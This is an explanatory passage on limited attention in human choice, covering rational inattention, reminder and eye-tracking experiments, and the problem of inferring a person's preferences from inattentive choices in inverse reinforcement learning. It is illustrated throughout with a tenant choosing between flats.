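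The experiments suggest that both effects exist. Bushong and colleagues asked people to imagine buying a $500 phone and being offered $5 off for filling in a 15-minute survey. Of those told they had expected to pay between $490 and $510, 58% would fill in the survey, compared with 44% of those told they had expected to pay between $190 and $810. The first group was also told they had expected a wider range of times for the shopping trip, which should make 15 minutes feel shorter. Somerville (2022), in *Range‐Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, also found relative thinking in a laboratory experiment with consumer products. Price increases that widened the range of prices led people to buy more.

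Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, tested a suggestion by Bushong and colleagues that relative thinking dominates in simple choices and focusing in complex ones. They asked 1,603 people to rank four work contracts. Two contracts stayed the same, one with less work and one with more pay, and the other two widened the range of either pay or work. Widening the range made almost no difference when the contracts had two attributes, as 48.1% preferred the contract with less work when the range of work was wide and 47.3% did when the range of pay was wide. With four attributes, the figures were 43.4% and 30.5%, so people gave more weight to whatever had the wider range, as focusing predicts. Focusing also appeared with two attributes when participants could earn a bonus for answering within 30 seconds.

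The experiment therefore supports half of the suggestion. Focusing grew with complexity, but relative thinking did not appear in the simple choices, even though Bushong and colleagues had found it with a very similar design. A flat has dozens of attributes and people often choose one in a hurry, so focusing seems the better guess for the tenant. Still, a learner would need to know how many attributes the tenant had in mind, and how rushed they were, before it could tell which way to correct.

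### Gabaix's simplified rule

Gabaix proposes a model called sparsity, in which people do respond to what is at stake but work out where to attend by a shortcut. This spares them the regress of calculations about calculations. In his model, a person first solves an easier problem in which losses are quadratic and the considerations are unrelated to one another. They then choose the best action given the weights this produces. If the cost of attention is proportional to the weight, the weight on a consideration is

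m = max(0, 1 − κ / (b² σ²))

where b is how far one unit of the consideration should move the action, and σ² and κ are as before. This is the price-setting manager's rule under rational inattention, for a loss of half the square of any gap, so for a single consideration the shortcut and the optimum can coincide.

They differ when considerations are related. Suppose that noise and exhaust fumes from a busy road each have b²σ² equal to 0.8κ, which is below the threshold, so the person ignores both. If the two always rise and fall together and matter equally, they act like a single consideration with b twice as large. Its b²σ² is 3.2κ, so it should get a weight of about 0.69, but the person gives it none because they judge each effect separately.

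Gabaix also fitted a variant of this rule to published estimates of attention, most of them for add-on costs such as taxes and shipping. In the fitted version, people ignore anything worth less than 3% of the price and give it a weight of one half only when it is worth about 20%. If this held for flats, the tenant would ignore 1,500 euros' worth of quiet on any lease above 50,000 euros. A person who was only saving effort would have no reason to do that, because 1,500 euros buys just as much whatever the rent. So attention in this model rises with the stakes, as it should, but the person wrongly judges the stakes partly relative to the price.

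### Wrong beliefs about where to look

A person can also allocate attention sensibly given their beliefs and still do badly because one of those beliefs is false. This is one of the mental gaps that Handel and Schwartzstein distinguish from frictions. The two differ in what would change the person's behaviour. The earlier tenant rightly thought there was a 20% chance that B was quieter, so a visit was worth 100 euros. A second tenant might put the chance at 5% when it is really 60%, so that a visit seems worth 25 euros but is actually worth 300. If a visit costs 150 euros, neither tenant will go. Cutting the cost to 75 euros would persuade only the first tenant, while telling both the true chances and leaving the cost at 150 would persuade only the second.

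Handel and Schwartzstein conclude that the cause of inattention matters most to someone who wants to change how people search. Someone who steers people strongly towards better options mainly needs to know what the options are really worth to them. The cause therefore matters less for an assistant that picks the flat itself, provided that it knows what quiet is worth to the tenant. It matters more for an assistant that offers the tenant an easier way to check, and that offer may have no effect.

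*Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) explains why experience often fails to correct such beliefs. In its model, people ignore any data that their current beliefs imply is useless for their decisions, even though attending to it would take almost no effort. The main example is a patient who takes a cold medicine. Suppose the patient recovers quickly from 60% of colds with or without the medicine, but is certain that the figure without it is 30%. They track their recoveries with the medicine, correctly arrive at 60%, and conclude that it doubles their chance of a quick recovery. They see no reason to count quick recoveries without it, because they think they already know that rate. They will keep buying the medicine as long as it costs less than 30% of what a quick recovery is worth to them.

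Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call an error like this attentionally stable, meaning that the data the person notices never makes the true explanation look overwhelmingly better than their own. The patient would find the mistake if they paid full attention. They would also find it if they were wrong about the 30% but unsure enough to have a reason to keep count. A large error can therefore outlast a small one if it makes the person so confident that they stop looking. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite seaweed farmers in Indonesia who persistently ignored the size of the pods they planted, although they had rich data that could have taught them that size mattered.

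Similarly, a tenant who is convinced that traffic noise doesn't affect their sleep has no reason to compare their nights on busy and quiet streets, so they could live in noisy flats for years without learning whether it does. An assistant could make this worse. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues warn that people who delegate to others or to algorithms may get answers only to the questions they thought to ask, and never discover that they were the wrong questions. If the tenant asks about rent and floor space and the assistant reports only those, the tenant loses even the chance of noticing the noise by accident.

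### Usefulness and bias in one equation

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, combine sensible simplification and bias in a single model. They build on value-guided construal, a theory that Ho and colleagues put forward in 2022. A construal is a simplified picture of a task that includes some of its elements and leaves out the rest. A driver who wants to overtake, for example, needs to picture the car ahead and the car in the passing lane, but not the one parked at the roadside. The probability that a person uses construal C is

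P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + H(C))

V(C) is how well the person would actually do if they planned as though only the elements in C existed. |C| is the number of elements, which represents the effort of keeping them in mind. H(C) is the bias term, which makes a construal more or less likely for reasons unrelated to its usefulness in the present task, such as the bright colour of a traffic cone or a habit from somewhere else. A driver from southern California may tend to overlook ice, while one from North Dakota looks out for it.

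In one of their simulations, driving on ice can make a car slide sideways, and hitting a parked car loses the driver 100 points. A driver with a moderate bias of −10 against noticing ice crosses one icy patch but avoids another, where the stakes are high enough to overcome the bias. They aren't high enough to overcome a bias of −100, so a driver with that bias crosses both patches and risks sliding into the parked cars.

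Suppose that one unit is 100 euros and that the tenant always considers the money. If they leave out the quiet, they take A and gain 10, minus 1 for considering one element, for a net 9. If they include it, they take B and gain 15, minus 2, for a net 13. Without any bias, they include the quiet 98% of the time. With a bias of −6 against it, they include it only 12% of the time. They would also include it 12% of the time if they had no bias but considering the quiet cost 7 units instead of 1. Leaving it out would then be sensible, since including it would bring only 7 after costs, compared with 9 for leaving it out.

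The equation contains both causes, but behaviour may reveal only their sum, so the bias term is hard to infer. Banerjee and colleagues fix the cost at 1 for every element. If some elements are harder to keep in mind than others, the extra effort ends up in the bias term, and a learner will "correct" something that was saving the person effort. Wrong beliefs also end up there, because V(C) measures how useful a construal actually is, not how useful the person thinks it is.

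### When a weighting is a bias

This suggests that a weighting is a bias by the person's own standards if they could have attended differently, without using more attention, and served their aims better on average. We should judge this by the person's own aims but the true probabilities, because if we used the probabilities they believe, a false belief could never lead to a bias.

The tenant with the photographs meets the criterion, since thinking about the quiet instead would have left them 500 euros better off. The tenant who rightly judged a visit not worth 150 euros doesn't meet it. The tenant who is wrongly sure that noise doesn't affect their sleep meets it if noticing how they slept would have taken no more effort than noticing what they did instead. We needn't blame this tenant, since nothing they believed gave them a reason to check.

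We can sometimes detect a bias without knowing what quiet is worth. If a tenant chooses B when the list has only flats A and B, but chooses A once the larger flat is added, and they learn nothing new about A or B from the larger flat, at least one of those choices was a mistake (unless they were indifferent). This argument assumes that the larger flat doesn't change what living in A or B will be like. Kőszegi and Szeidl likewise assume explicitly that focus affects what people choose but not what they experience afterwards. That seems right for a flat that someone will live in long after forgetting the list. Bushong and colleagues are less sure that it always holds. The difference between losing $5 and losing $10 may really feel smaller to someone who might have lost $100, and they say that their model can't be used to determine when relative thinking is a mistake. Enke (2024), in *The Cognitive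 Turn in Behavioral Economics*, argues that many patterns once attributed to unusual preferences are errors in processing information, but he has little doubt that many others reflect genuine preferences. Where the weighting changes the experience, we can't apply the criterion until we know by how much.

It also gives no answer when we don't know what to count as a cost. Economists can make almost any neglect look optimal by adding a large enough cost of thinking. Goldin and Reck (2018) point out in *Rationalizations and Mistakes* that such a cost may be a real loss to the person or just a device for fitting their behaviour. They call this uncertainty normative ambiguity. If thinking about traffic makes the tenant miserable, ignoring it may serve them well, but a cost added only to make the equation fit doesn't justify ignoring it.

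The tenant with a settled policy of ignoring noise raises a different problem, because the criterion takes the person's aims as given and this tenant's aims conflict. The policy costs them 500 euros on this lease if we use the value they would place on quiet were they to count it, but nothing if we accept their decision not to count it. The criterion gives us no way to choose between these standards.

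## Experiments that test whether attention is allocated well

We can't easily tell whether a real tenant weighed noise sensibly, because nobody else knows what quiet is worth to them. Experimenters avoid this problem by paying participants cash, so the value of every outcome is known in advance. They can then test whether people notice more when more is at stake, whether they know how much they miss, and what they assume about the things they overlook.

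### Counting coloured balls

Dean and Neligh (2018) tested Caplin and Dean's two conditions in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. They showed people a screen of red and blue balls and paid them according to how well their action suited the number of red ones. With no time limit, anyone who found counting effortless would have counted every time and made no mistakes, but people generally did not do this.

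One of the four experiments had two possible numbers of red balls and two actions, and varied the reward for choosing correctly. Eighty-one percent of subjects showed no significant violation of either condition. Dean and Neligh admit that this test is easy to pass. In a task this simple, the conditions roughly require people to be right more often than wrong and to be no less accurate when the reward is larger, so someone who looked with the same moderate care whatever the reward would pass.

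Another experiment gives better evidence that people adjust what they look for. It tested the prediction that adding a new option can make an existing one more popular, because the new option makes it worth finding out which state they are in. The existing option did become more popular, and the effect was strong enough to rule out models in which attention is fixed and only the choice is noisy, including the usual formula in reward learning.

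The Shannon cost predicted behaviour less well. Accuracy rose less with the reward than it predicts, and people found it easier to tell 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50, although the Shannon cost implies that the two tasks are equally hard. A weak response to rewards is optimal if each further gain in accuracy costs more than the Shannon formula assumes, so it doesn't show that people attended badly. The costs that would explain people's behaviour also varied widely between subjects, so a learner couldn't measure the cost of attention in a few people and apply it to everyone.

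### Paying for reminders

People can attend as well as their limits allow and still be wrong about what those limits are. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, tested whether people correctly value tools that make attention easier, such as reminders. Suppose someone earns a reward r for completing a task, q is the chance that they complete it, and K(q) is the cost of making the chance that high. If they choose q optimally, the task is worth

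V(r) = max over q of [r · q − K(q)]

When the reward rises by a dollar, the person gains about q dollars, because they collect the extra dollar with probability q. They may also try a little harder, but for a small change in reward this adds almost nothing to V, because they had already balanced effort against reward. If q₁ is the chance of completing the task with the tool and q₀ the chance without it, the most they should pay for the tool is V₁ − V₀, and each extra dollar of reward should raise this amount by q₁ − q₀. For example, if reminders raise the chance from 40% to 70%, willingness to pay should rise by about 30 cents for each dollar added to the reward.

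The test looks at how much willingness to pay increases when the bonus rises, because the amount people will pay at a single bonus level is ambiguous. In the experiment with reminders, people would pay an average of 51 cents for three emails when the bonus was $3, although the emails raised their expected bonus by about 87 cents. They may just have disliked getting emails, but that dislike would be the same with a $4 bonus, so it doesn't affect the increase.

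In that experiment, 2,306 participants could earn a bonus of $3, $4, $11 or $12 by completing a survey. The survey opened after a delay of two days to six weeks and stayed open for a week. Before learning which bonus and delay applied to them, participants said what they would pay for the reminder emails at every combination. For 90% of participants, Bronchetti and colleagues then decided at random who got the emails, which let them measure how much the emails actually helped.

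In another experiment, 1,465 people looked at images of 100 sums, such as 10 + 12 = 23, and judged whether more of the sums were correct or incorrect. They could pay for an easier version. Some were offered a shorter image with 10 sums, and others a clearer one in which 95% of the sums were correct or 95% were incorrect, instead of 60%.

| Tool | Increase in willingness to pay per extra dollar, if people valued the tool correctly | Actual increase |
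|---|---|---|
| Reminders, bonus of $3 or $4 | 29 cents | 7 cents |
| Reminders, bonus of $11 or $12 | 16 cents | 2 cents |
| Shorter image | 19 cents | 10 cents |
| Clearer image | 26 cents | −1 cent |

The figures for the images come from the first of two rounds. By the second round, participants had tried both the hard and the easy version, but willingness to pay rose by only 3 cents per dollar for either tool. Telling people their scores did not help. It made willingness to pay less responsive to the reward among those offered the shorter image, especially those who happened to have done no better on the short images in the first round. They seem to have read too much into a few disappointing results.

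The remaining experiment took place on an online education platform, where 1,373 students and recent graduates had signed up for an eight-week coding course. The planning tool was a link that put three 15-minute sessions into their calendars. Bronchetti and colleagues paid some people to do the lessons and others to click the link. If people choose optimally, offering a dollar for planning should increase the number who finish the lessons by as much as offering a dollar for lessons increases the number who plan. V now depends on both payments. Its derivative with respect to the lesson payment is the chance of finishing, and its derivative with respect to the planning payment is the chance of planning. Differentiating each chance with respect to the other payment gives the same second derivative of V, so the two effects must be equal.

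In the first week, a dollar for planning raised completion by 3.8 percentage points, while a dollar for lessons raised planning by 2.5 points. The difference also suggests that people undervalued the tool, but it is smaller than its standard error, so the education experiment alone can't reject optimal choice.

### What the shortfall means

Willingness to pay rose too little in the other two experiments, but that doesn't prove that people are biased about reminders in general. They might know how well reminders work on average but not how well these particular ones would work. A sensible person would then rely partly on the average, and so undervalue unusually effective reminders and overvalue unusually weak ones.

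Bronchetti and colleagues could check this because the effect of their reminders varied widely, from a fall of 7 percentage points in completion to a rise of 40 across the eight combinations of delay and high or low bonus. If people had been relying on a sensible average, they would have overvalued the weakest reminders. Instead they acted as if every effect were only 16% of its real size, which amounts to assuming from the start that reminders do nothing. That assumption would be reasonable only if reminders often had no effect and sometimes did harm. So people seem to have been biased, at least in this setting.

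The bias is in what people expect of their own attention, so it doesn't show that they attended badly during the task, although someone who misjudges their own forgetfulness may well do that too. It also doesn't imply that people would always pay too little for help. In the group offered the shorter image, feedback seems to have raised the total amount people would pay while making it less sensitive to the reward. They may have realised that the short images saved them time, taking 44 seconds on average compared with 87 for the long ones.

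So if the tenant turns down help, that is weak evidence that they don't need it. Suppose an assistant offers to remind them about noise just before each viewing, and they say no. They may find such messages annoying, or they may wrongly believe that they will remember to listen.

### Coins and coloured boxes

Conlon's experiment, mentioned earlier, shows what people do with facts they already have. Each participant made 80 choices between two options, and one choice decided their bonus. Option A was a sure sum, averaging about 40 cents, plus a lottery ticket. Option B was some pennies, nickels and dimes, plus three coloured boxes. Each box was worth 20 cents if it was the participant's favourite of three colours, 10 cents if it was their second favourite, and nothing if it was their least favourite.

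If a participant weighed everything equally, an extra 10 cents from any source would raise their chance of choosing the better-paid option by about 13 percentage points. The table shows the results for the first 20 choices, before any reminders.

| Source of the extra 10 cents | Rise in the chance of choosing that option (percentage points) | Shortfall compared with the sure sum |
|---|---|---|
| Sure sum | 12.8 | – |
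| Coins | 9.6 | 25% |
| Boxes | 4.5 | 65% |
| Lottery | 1.4 | 89% |

Some of this pattern makes sense as a way to save effort. The sure sum varied more than anything else, so it most often decided which option was better. But the coins and the boxes varied by nearly the same amounts, so the stakes can't explain why people responded twice as strongly to coins. It may take more effort to recall what a red box is worth than what a dime is worth. If so, it was reasonable to give the boxes less weight, and the gap between coins and boxes is not in itself evidence of a bias. But the plain Shannon cost can't explain the gap, because it makes choices depend only on payoffs.

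The effect of the reminders is harder to explain as a saving of effort. From the 21st choice on, most participants saw messages with information such as the value of 12 pennies. They had to correctly answer a question showing they understood that the feature in the message was chosen at random. Even so, responsiveness to that feature rose by 69%, while responsiveness to the other features fell by about 10%. Because there were many other features, those losses added up to about 75% of the gain. The reminders seem to have shifted attention between features more than they increased it. An assistant that keeps mentioning noise may therefore make a tenant less likely to notice damp.

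After the messages stopped, people continued to give the feature extra attention over the next 20 choices. But if messages about a different feature replaced them, attention to the first feature dropped back to where it would have been with no reminder.

### Why a default of zero is hard to explain

Rational inattention allows people to overlook a lot, but it assumes that they make good use of what they know. Someone who doesn't look at a box should therefore value it at its average of 10 cents. But Conlon's reminders raised demand for option B even though they were neither good nor bad news on average. This suggests that people valued an overlooked box at nothing, or at least at less than its average.

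To win the lottery, a participant had to roll a total of 12 or less with five dice. The chance of this is about 10%, but participants put it at 27% on average. For the last 20 choices, Conlon told some of them the true odds. Since these were worse than participants believed on average, a Bayesian who had been counting the lottery at its believed value would have chosen option A less often. Instead, demand for A rose by 5.1 percentage points. In another group, which saw a message that mentioned the lottery but not the odds, demand rose by 9.1 points. Even people who had guessed the odds correctly chose A more often after being told them.

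Conlon considers whether participants were too pessimistic about the boxes, which seems unlikely because the instructions said that each colour was equally likely and people had seen 20 sets of boxes before the messages began. The messages might also have reassured people who disliked being unsure what a feature was worth, but that reassurance should have lasted, and the effect disappeared as soon as messages about something else began.

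The Bayesian account can explain why people responded less to boxes than to coins if we assume that some features take more effort to process, but this doesn't explain a default of zero. A participant who found the boxes too tiresome to look at could have counted the three of them as 30 cents for option B every time. This would have taken less effort than looking at them and led to better choices than ignoring them.

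People can clearly take prior probabilities into account. In one of Dean and Neligh's experiments, the probability of each state varied, and subjects mostly adjusted for it, with little sign of the common error of base-rate neglect. But they had to judge only one thing, the number of red balls. In Conlon's experiment, people had eight features to keep in mind, and when they forgot one, they also failed to account for its average value. Choosing a flat is much more like Conlon's task.

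### Recovering preferences with paired experiments

If reminders distort attention, it is risky to infer what people value from how they react to information. Many economists do this by giving information to one group and none to another. In the lottery, for example, an analyst who knew only that people chose it more often after receiving bad news about their chance of winning might conclude that they preferred not to win.

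Giving both groups a message about the same feature, and varying only the value it reports, leads them to pay that feature similar attention. Any difference between the groups then points in the right direction, but its size can still be far off, because a preference is measured relative to another feature, which no message has described. In Conlon's experiment, a cent was worth the same whether it came from a box or a coin. Yet this method implied that boxes mattered 47% more to people than coins when the messages described a box, and only 31% as much as coins when they described a coin.

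Conlon's remedy is to run two such experiments side by side, which he calls parallel active control-group experiments. In one, the messages describe boxes, and the analyst measures how strongly people respond to the value of the box in the message. In the other, the messages describe coins, and the analyst measures the response to the coin. Dividing the first response by the second gives

(v_box · θ_box) / (v_coin · θ_coin)

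where v is the value of the feature and θ is the attention it gets while a message describes it. If the messages draw equal attention to boxes and coins, the two θs cancel and the true relative value remains. The attention doesn't have to be full, as long as it is equal. In the experiment, people responded to an extra 10 cents by 13.3 percentage points for a described box and 12.1 for a described coin. The method therefore put the value of boxes at about 1.1 times that of coins, within 11% of the truth. Without any messages, the estimate was 0.53.

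To use this with tenants, a researcher could show two groups the same listings, one with a message about the noise level and the other with a message about the rent. The researcher would then measure how much more often the first group chose a flat when it was quieter, and how much more often the second group chose it when it was cheaper. Comparing the two would indicate what quiet is worth in euros. The messages would have to appear next to the choice, since their effect is so easily displaced.

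The method's weak point is its assumption of equal attention. Conlon could check this assumption because he had set the values himself, but nobody can check it that way for quiet and rent. A sentence about lorries at five in the morning may well draw more attention than one about 80 euros a month, and the method would then overestimate the value of quiet. Even in the experiment, the assumption looked slightly less secure among participants who knew every value, because the gap between the estimate and the true value came close to statistical significance.

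### Where people look

Another group of experiments tracks people's eyes while they choose. People tend to choose the option they have looked at longer, and the one they looked at last. The attentional drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich, Armel and Rangel introduced in 2010, explains this with a running tally of evidence. The tally drifts up or down with some random noise, and the person chooses the left option if it reaches an upper limit and the right option if it reaches a lower one. Its average drift depends on where they are looking:

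- looking left: d · (V_left − θ · V_right)
- looking right: d · (θ · V_left − V_right)

V is an option's value, d is the speed at which evidence builds up, and θ is a number from 0 to 1 that discounts the value of the option the person isn't looking at. θ works like an attention weight for a whole option, with a default of zero. If both options are worth 1 and θ is 0.5, the tally drifts towards whichever option the person is looking at.

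On this model, a look changes the choice by making the other option seem worse than it is, which would be a bias. Callaway (2019) suggests in *Attention Allocation in Decision Making as Optimal Sequential Sampling* that some of these apparent biases may be rational. In Callaway's model, each look takes a little time or effort and gives the person some noisy evidence about one option. After each look, they decide whether to stop and choose or to keep looking, and if so, where. The best policy depends on what they believe so far. Someone choosing among three snacks gains little by studying one that already seems the worst, so they concentrate on the other two. They then choose something they looked at a lot, even though looking at it did not inflate its value.

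This works less well for two options, because looking at either one is equally useful for comparing them if the person is equally unsure about both. Callaway identified the two-option case as a remaining challenge for the model.

Unpleasant options are a sharp test of the drift-diffusion model. If both options are worth −1 and θ is 0.5, a person who looks left counts the right option as only −0.5. The tally then drifts toward the right option, so the model predicts that people will favour whichever option they are not looking at. Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel (2026) tested this in *Attention and range-normalized sequential integration in aversive value-based choices*, using choices between two lotteries in which people could only win money or only lose it. In the first study, 72 people each made 400 choices, and coloured dots showed the probabilities. In the second, 50 people made 340 choices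 between lotteries described in numbers.

The predicted reversal did not appear. When choosing between two losses, people still tended to choose the lottery they had looked at longer or last, and this tendency was about as strong as it was for gains. Eum and colleagues developed their analysis on half of the participants before examining the other half, and the result was the same in both. They note that they have not shown the tendencies for gains and losses to be exactly equal. But they would probably have detected the reversal that the model predicted.

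They argue that people judge each option by how far it is above the worst one available, so that even a loss counts as slightly positive. The discount then applies to this distance. In algebra, the option out of view counts as

θ · V + (1 − θ) · V_worst

so the default is the worst available value instead of zero. The expected losses in the first study ran from $4.50 to $5.50. With a θ of 0.75, which is close to their estimates, an overlooked lottery with an expected loss of $5 would count as a loss of about $5.13. With a default of zero, it would count as a loss of only $3.75 and look much too attractive.

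This may also bear on Conlon's result. The worst a coloured box could be was worthless, and the worst the lottery could do was pay nothing, so we can't tell from his data whether the default for what people overlook is zero or the worst case. The link is tentative because one experiment involves attention to features and the other attention to whole options. The difference between the two defaults would matter for drawbacks. A tenant who overlooks a flat's noise treats the flat as quiet if the default is no noise, but as badly noisy if the default is the worst case.

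Eum and colleagues also found signs that looking at an option adds a fixed bonus to it, regardless of its value, mainly in the study with dots. They don't claim that the pull never reverses, and Armel, Beaumel and Rangel found a reversal in 2008 when they showed unpleasant options one at a time. Eum and colleagues suggest that people may judge losses differently when they can avoid them altogether, which their own participants couldn't do.

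It is still unclear how much of the link between gaze and choice arises because gaze influences choice. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen proposed in 2026 that people look at an option partly because they have already settled on it. Eum and colleagues reply that this explains the last look better than it explains total looking time during the decision. Still, a learner that saw a tenant stare at the photographs of flat A could not tell from this alone whether the photographs were swaying the tenant or the tenant had already decided.

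### How far attention follows the stakes

The reminder experiment provides some of the clearest evidence that people pay more attention when more money is at stake. Raising the bonus by $8 increased survey completion by about 13 percentage points among people who got no reminders, but made almost no difference among people who got them. If the larger bonus had only made people more willing to spend 20 minutes on a survey, it should have worked at least as well on those who got reminders. So it must have worked partly by making people keep the survey in mind.

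But at the lower bonus, three reminder emails raised survey completion by 29 percentage points, more than twice as much as the extra $8 did. People undervalued the reminders, especially when there was a longer delay before the survey opened. The reminders helped more in those cases, yet people were willing to pay slightly less for them.

Attention therefore responds to stakes, and Dean and Neligh's results suggest that most people's responses are consistent with some cost of attention. Stakes don't explain why a redundant sentence about pennies changes what people choose, or why people count an overlooked feature as worth nothing when they know it is usually worth something. A tenant with 15,000 euros at stake would probably compare the flats more carefully than one with 1,500. But the more careful tenant might still overlook the noise because the listing didn't mention it, and would probably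 underestimate how much a reminder would help.

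## What a value learner can infer from inattentive choices

Because experimenters decide what a coloured box is worth, they can measure how much attention someone gave it. A value learner usually has only the person's choices, so it cannot separate how much the person values something from how much attention they paid to it.

Suppose the tenant with the striking photographs keeps choosing between flats like A and B, always with equally striking photographs, while the difference in rent varies. They take the quieter flat whenever it costs less than 600 euros extra. With enough observations, a learner will estimate this figure very precisely. But the figure is the value of quiet multiplied by its attention weight, here 1,500 × 0.4, and 1,000 × 0.6 or 600 × 1 would predict the same choices.

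A learner that aims at attended preferences can use the 600 directly, provided that later listings draw the tenant's attention in the same way. To find the tenant's full-attention preferences, it has to divide by the weight, which it must learn from another source. A learner that respects the tenant's policies also needs to know the reason for the weight, because a weight of 0.4 could come from photographs or from a decision to discount noise. If the tenant has resolved to ignore noise completely, the product is zero whatever quiet is worth, and the learner can't infer from any number of choices made under that policy what the tenant would pay for quiet if they counted it.

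A learner can often predict well without solving this problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how engineers inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. They also note that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, a difficulty that economists and machine learning researchers share. Choosing the wrong one does little harm as long as people pay attention in the same way in the cases the learner studied and the cases where it acts, but it can do a lot of harm once an assistant with its own noise readings chooses the flats.

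### Any reward can explain any behaviour

The problem goes beyond attention. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They make the learner's task as easy as they can by assuming that it already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it only has to find a reward function and a planner that together produce this behaviour.

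Every possible reward function fits the observed behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. A learner that picks one of these reward functions and maximises it could therefore fall short on the true one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

The obvious reply is that the learner should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation, and they find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any:

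- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always picks the worst option by their own standards.

A short program can turn any explanation that fits the behaviour into one of these three absurd ones. It runs the planner on the reward function to get the behaviour, then builds the absurd explanation from that behaviour. None of the three can therefore be much longer than the shortest explanation that fits. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation also produces one that fits equally well and is hardly any longer. A learner therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a tenant who likes quiet and pursues it imperfectly from one who hates quiet and is bad at avoiding it.

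These results assume a programming language in which such conversions are short, as they are in ordinary ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgments about rationality that vary between people. When psychologists asked people about a version of the Allais problem, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. But the proved part is enough to defeat the reply, since a preference for simplicity is little help if it doesn't distinguish a set of values from its opposite.

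The learner therefore needs assumptions that it cannot get from observation alone, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People must share some of them, because they constantly judge one another's motives and often agree.

Many such assumptions are easy to accept, such as the assumption that the tenant doesn't hate money. But ruling out absurd explanations doesn't settle the tenant's case, because a tenant could plausibly value quiet at 1,500 euros and give it a weight of 0.4, or value it at 600 euros and give it full weight. To choose between these explanations, a learner needs an assumption about attention itself, and researchers have tried several.

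### Assuming that people attend optimally

One approach is to assume the person is rationally inattentive and use Caplin and Dean's conditions to search for the payoffs, as Hoiles and colleagues do. Krishnamurthy (2025) sets out the method in general form in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*.

The learner needs to know how likely each state of the world is and how often the person takes each action in each state. It needs this for at least two environments with different rewards but the same attention cost, because with only one environment any attention cost would fit the data. It then writes the two conditions as inequalities, with the utilities and attention costs as unknowns, and outputs every combination that satisfies them. Krishnamurthy emphasises that each combination explains the data equally well.

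The condition on switching actions can narrow down preferences by itself. Suppose many similar tenants choose between flats like A and B, where B costs 1,000 euros more. B is quieter in 40% of the cases where the tenant took A and in 90% of the cases where the tenant took B. If quiet is worth v euros to each tenant, those who took A gave up 0.4v on average to save 1,000 euros, so v is at most 2,500. Those who took B paid 1,000 euros for 0.9v on average, so v is at least 1,111. This range is wide, but it contains the true value of 1,500, even though many of the tenants who took A made a mistake.

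This calculation requires the learner to know what 1,000 euros is worth to the tenants. Krishnamurthy points out that the test loses its power when the utilities and the attention costs are both unknown. Requiring the inequalities to hold with some margin excludes the trivial case of a person who is indifferent between all outcomes, but it does not identify which of the remaining explanations is right.

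Hoiles and colleagues applied the method to about 140,000 YouTube videos. They treated the commenters on each category of video, such as gaming or news, as a single agent. The state was whether a video had more than 10,000 views after one day. The action was the number of comments after two days, high or low, combined with whether likes exceeded dislikes, fell short of them or roughly matched them. Of the 153 possible pairs of categories, 45 passed the test with some attention cost. These were all the possible pairs among ten of the 18 categories, and those ten contained 90% of the videos. With the Shannon cost, only two categories passed.

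The recovered utilities predicted commenting with 83% accuracy, and suggested that people prefer to comment on popular videos. This is good evidence that the method can predict behavior, but weaker evidence that it found what anyone values, because a video with more viewers will get more comments whatever its viewers prefer. In this dataset, videos with ten times as many views had roughly 7.6 times as many comments. The utilities also describe groups averaging about 3,500 people, so they may not match any individual's preferences.

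The method can also go wrong when the learner knows exactly what money is worth. If striking photographs lead tenants to take A although they all know that B is quieter, the learner concludes that v is at most 1,000, just as it would if it took their choices at face value. Because the method assumes that the tenants attended optimally, the learner treats their distraction as evidence that they don't care much about quiet.

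### Inferring a bias from known rewards

In attention-aware inverse planning, Banerjee and colleagues instead assume that the learner knows what the person wants, and try to infer the person's attentional biases. They use the model described earlier, in which people plan with a simplified picture of their task.

The learner starts with records of what the person did in each situation, the rewards, and a list of possible biases, such as one against noticing ice. It also assumes that the person chose a single picture at the start and kept to it. For any set of bias strengths, it can calculate how likely the person was to adopt each picture and how likely each picture was to lead to the observed behaviour. It combines these probabilities across all the pictures and chooses the bias strengths that make the behaviour most probable.

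In the driving example with the two icy patches, a car on ice slips sideways 40% of the time, and a slip at the second patch could send it into a parked car. Moderately and strongly biased drivers behave differently only at that second patch, so a learner with data from only the first could not tell them apart. It needs data from situations that differ in how much harm overlooking the ice could do.

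Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated drivers with random biases about ice, traffic cones and parked cars. Each driver made 125 trips across 25 road layouts. The method recovered the biases about cones and ice well, but it was much less accurate about parked cars. Drivers lose 10 points for hitting a cone, so their bias often determines whether they avoid one. They lose 100 points for hitting a parked car, and the trip ends, so they notice the parked cars that matter even when they are somewhat biased against noticing them. Quite different biases about parked cars can therefore produce the same route.

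The more consequential biases were therefore harder to identify. This is partly reassuring, because a bias that never changes what a driver does near parked cars does no harm there. But the same bias could change the driver's behavior where the stakes are slightly lower, and the learner would have had no earlier evidence of it.

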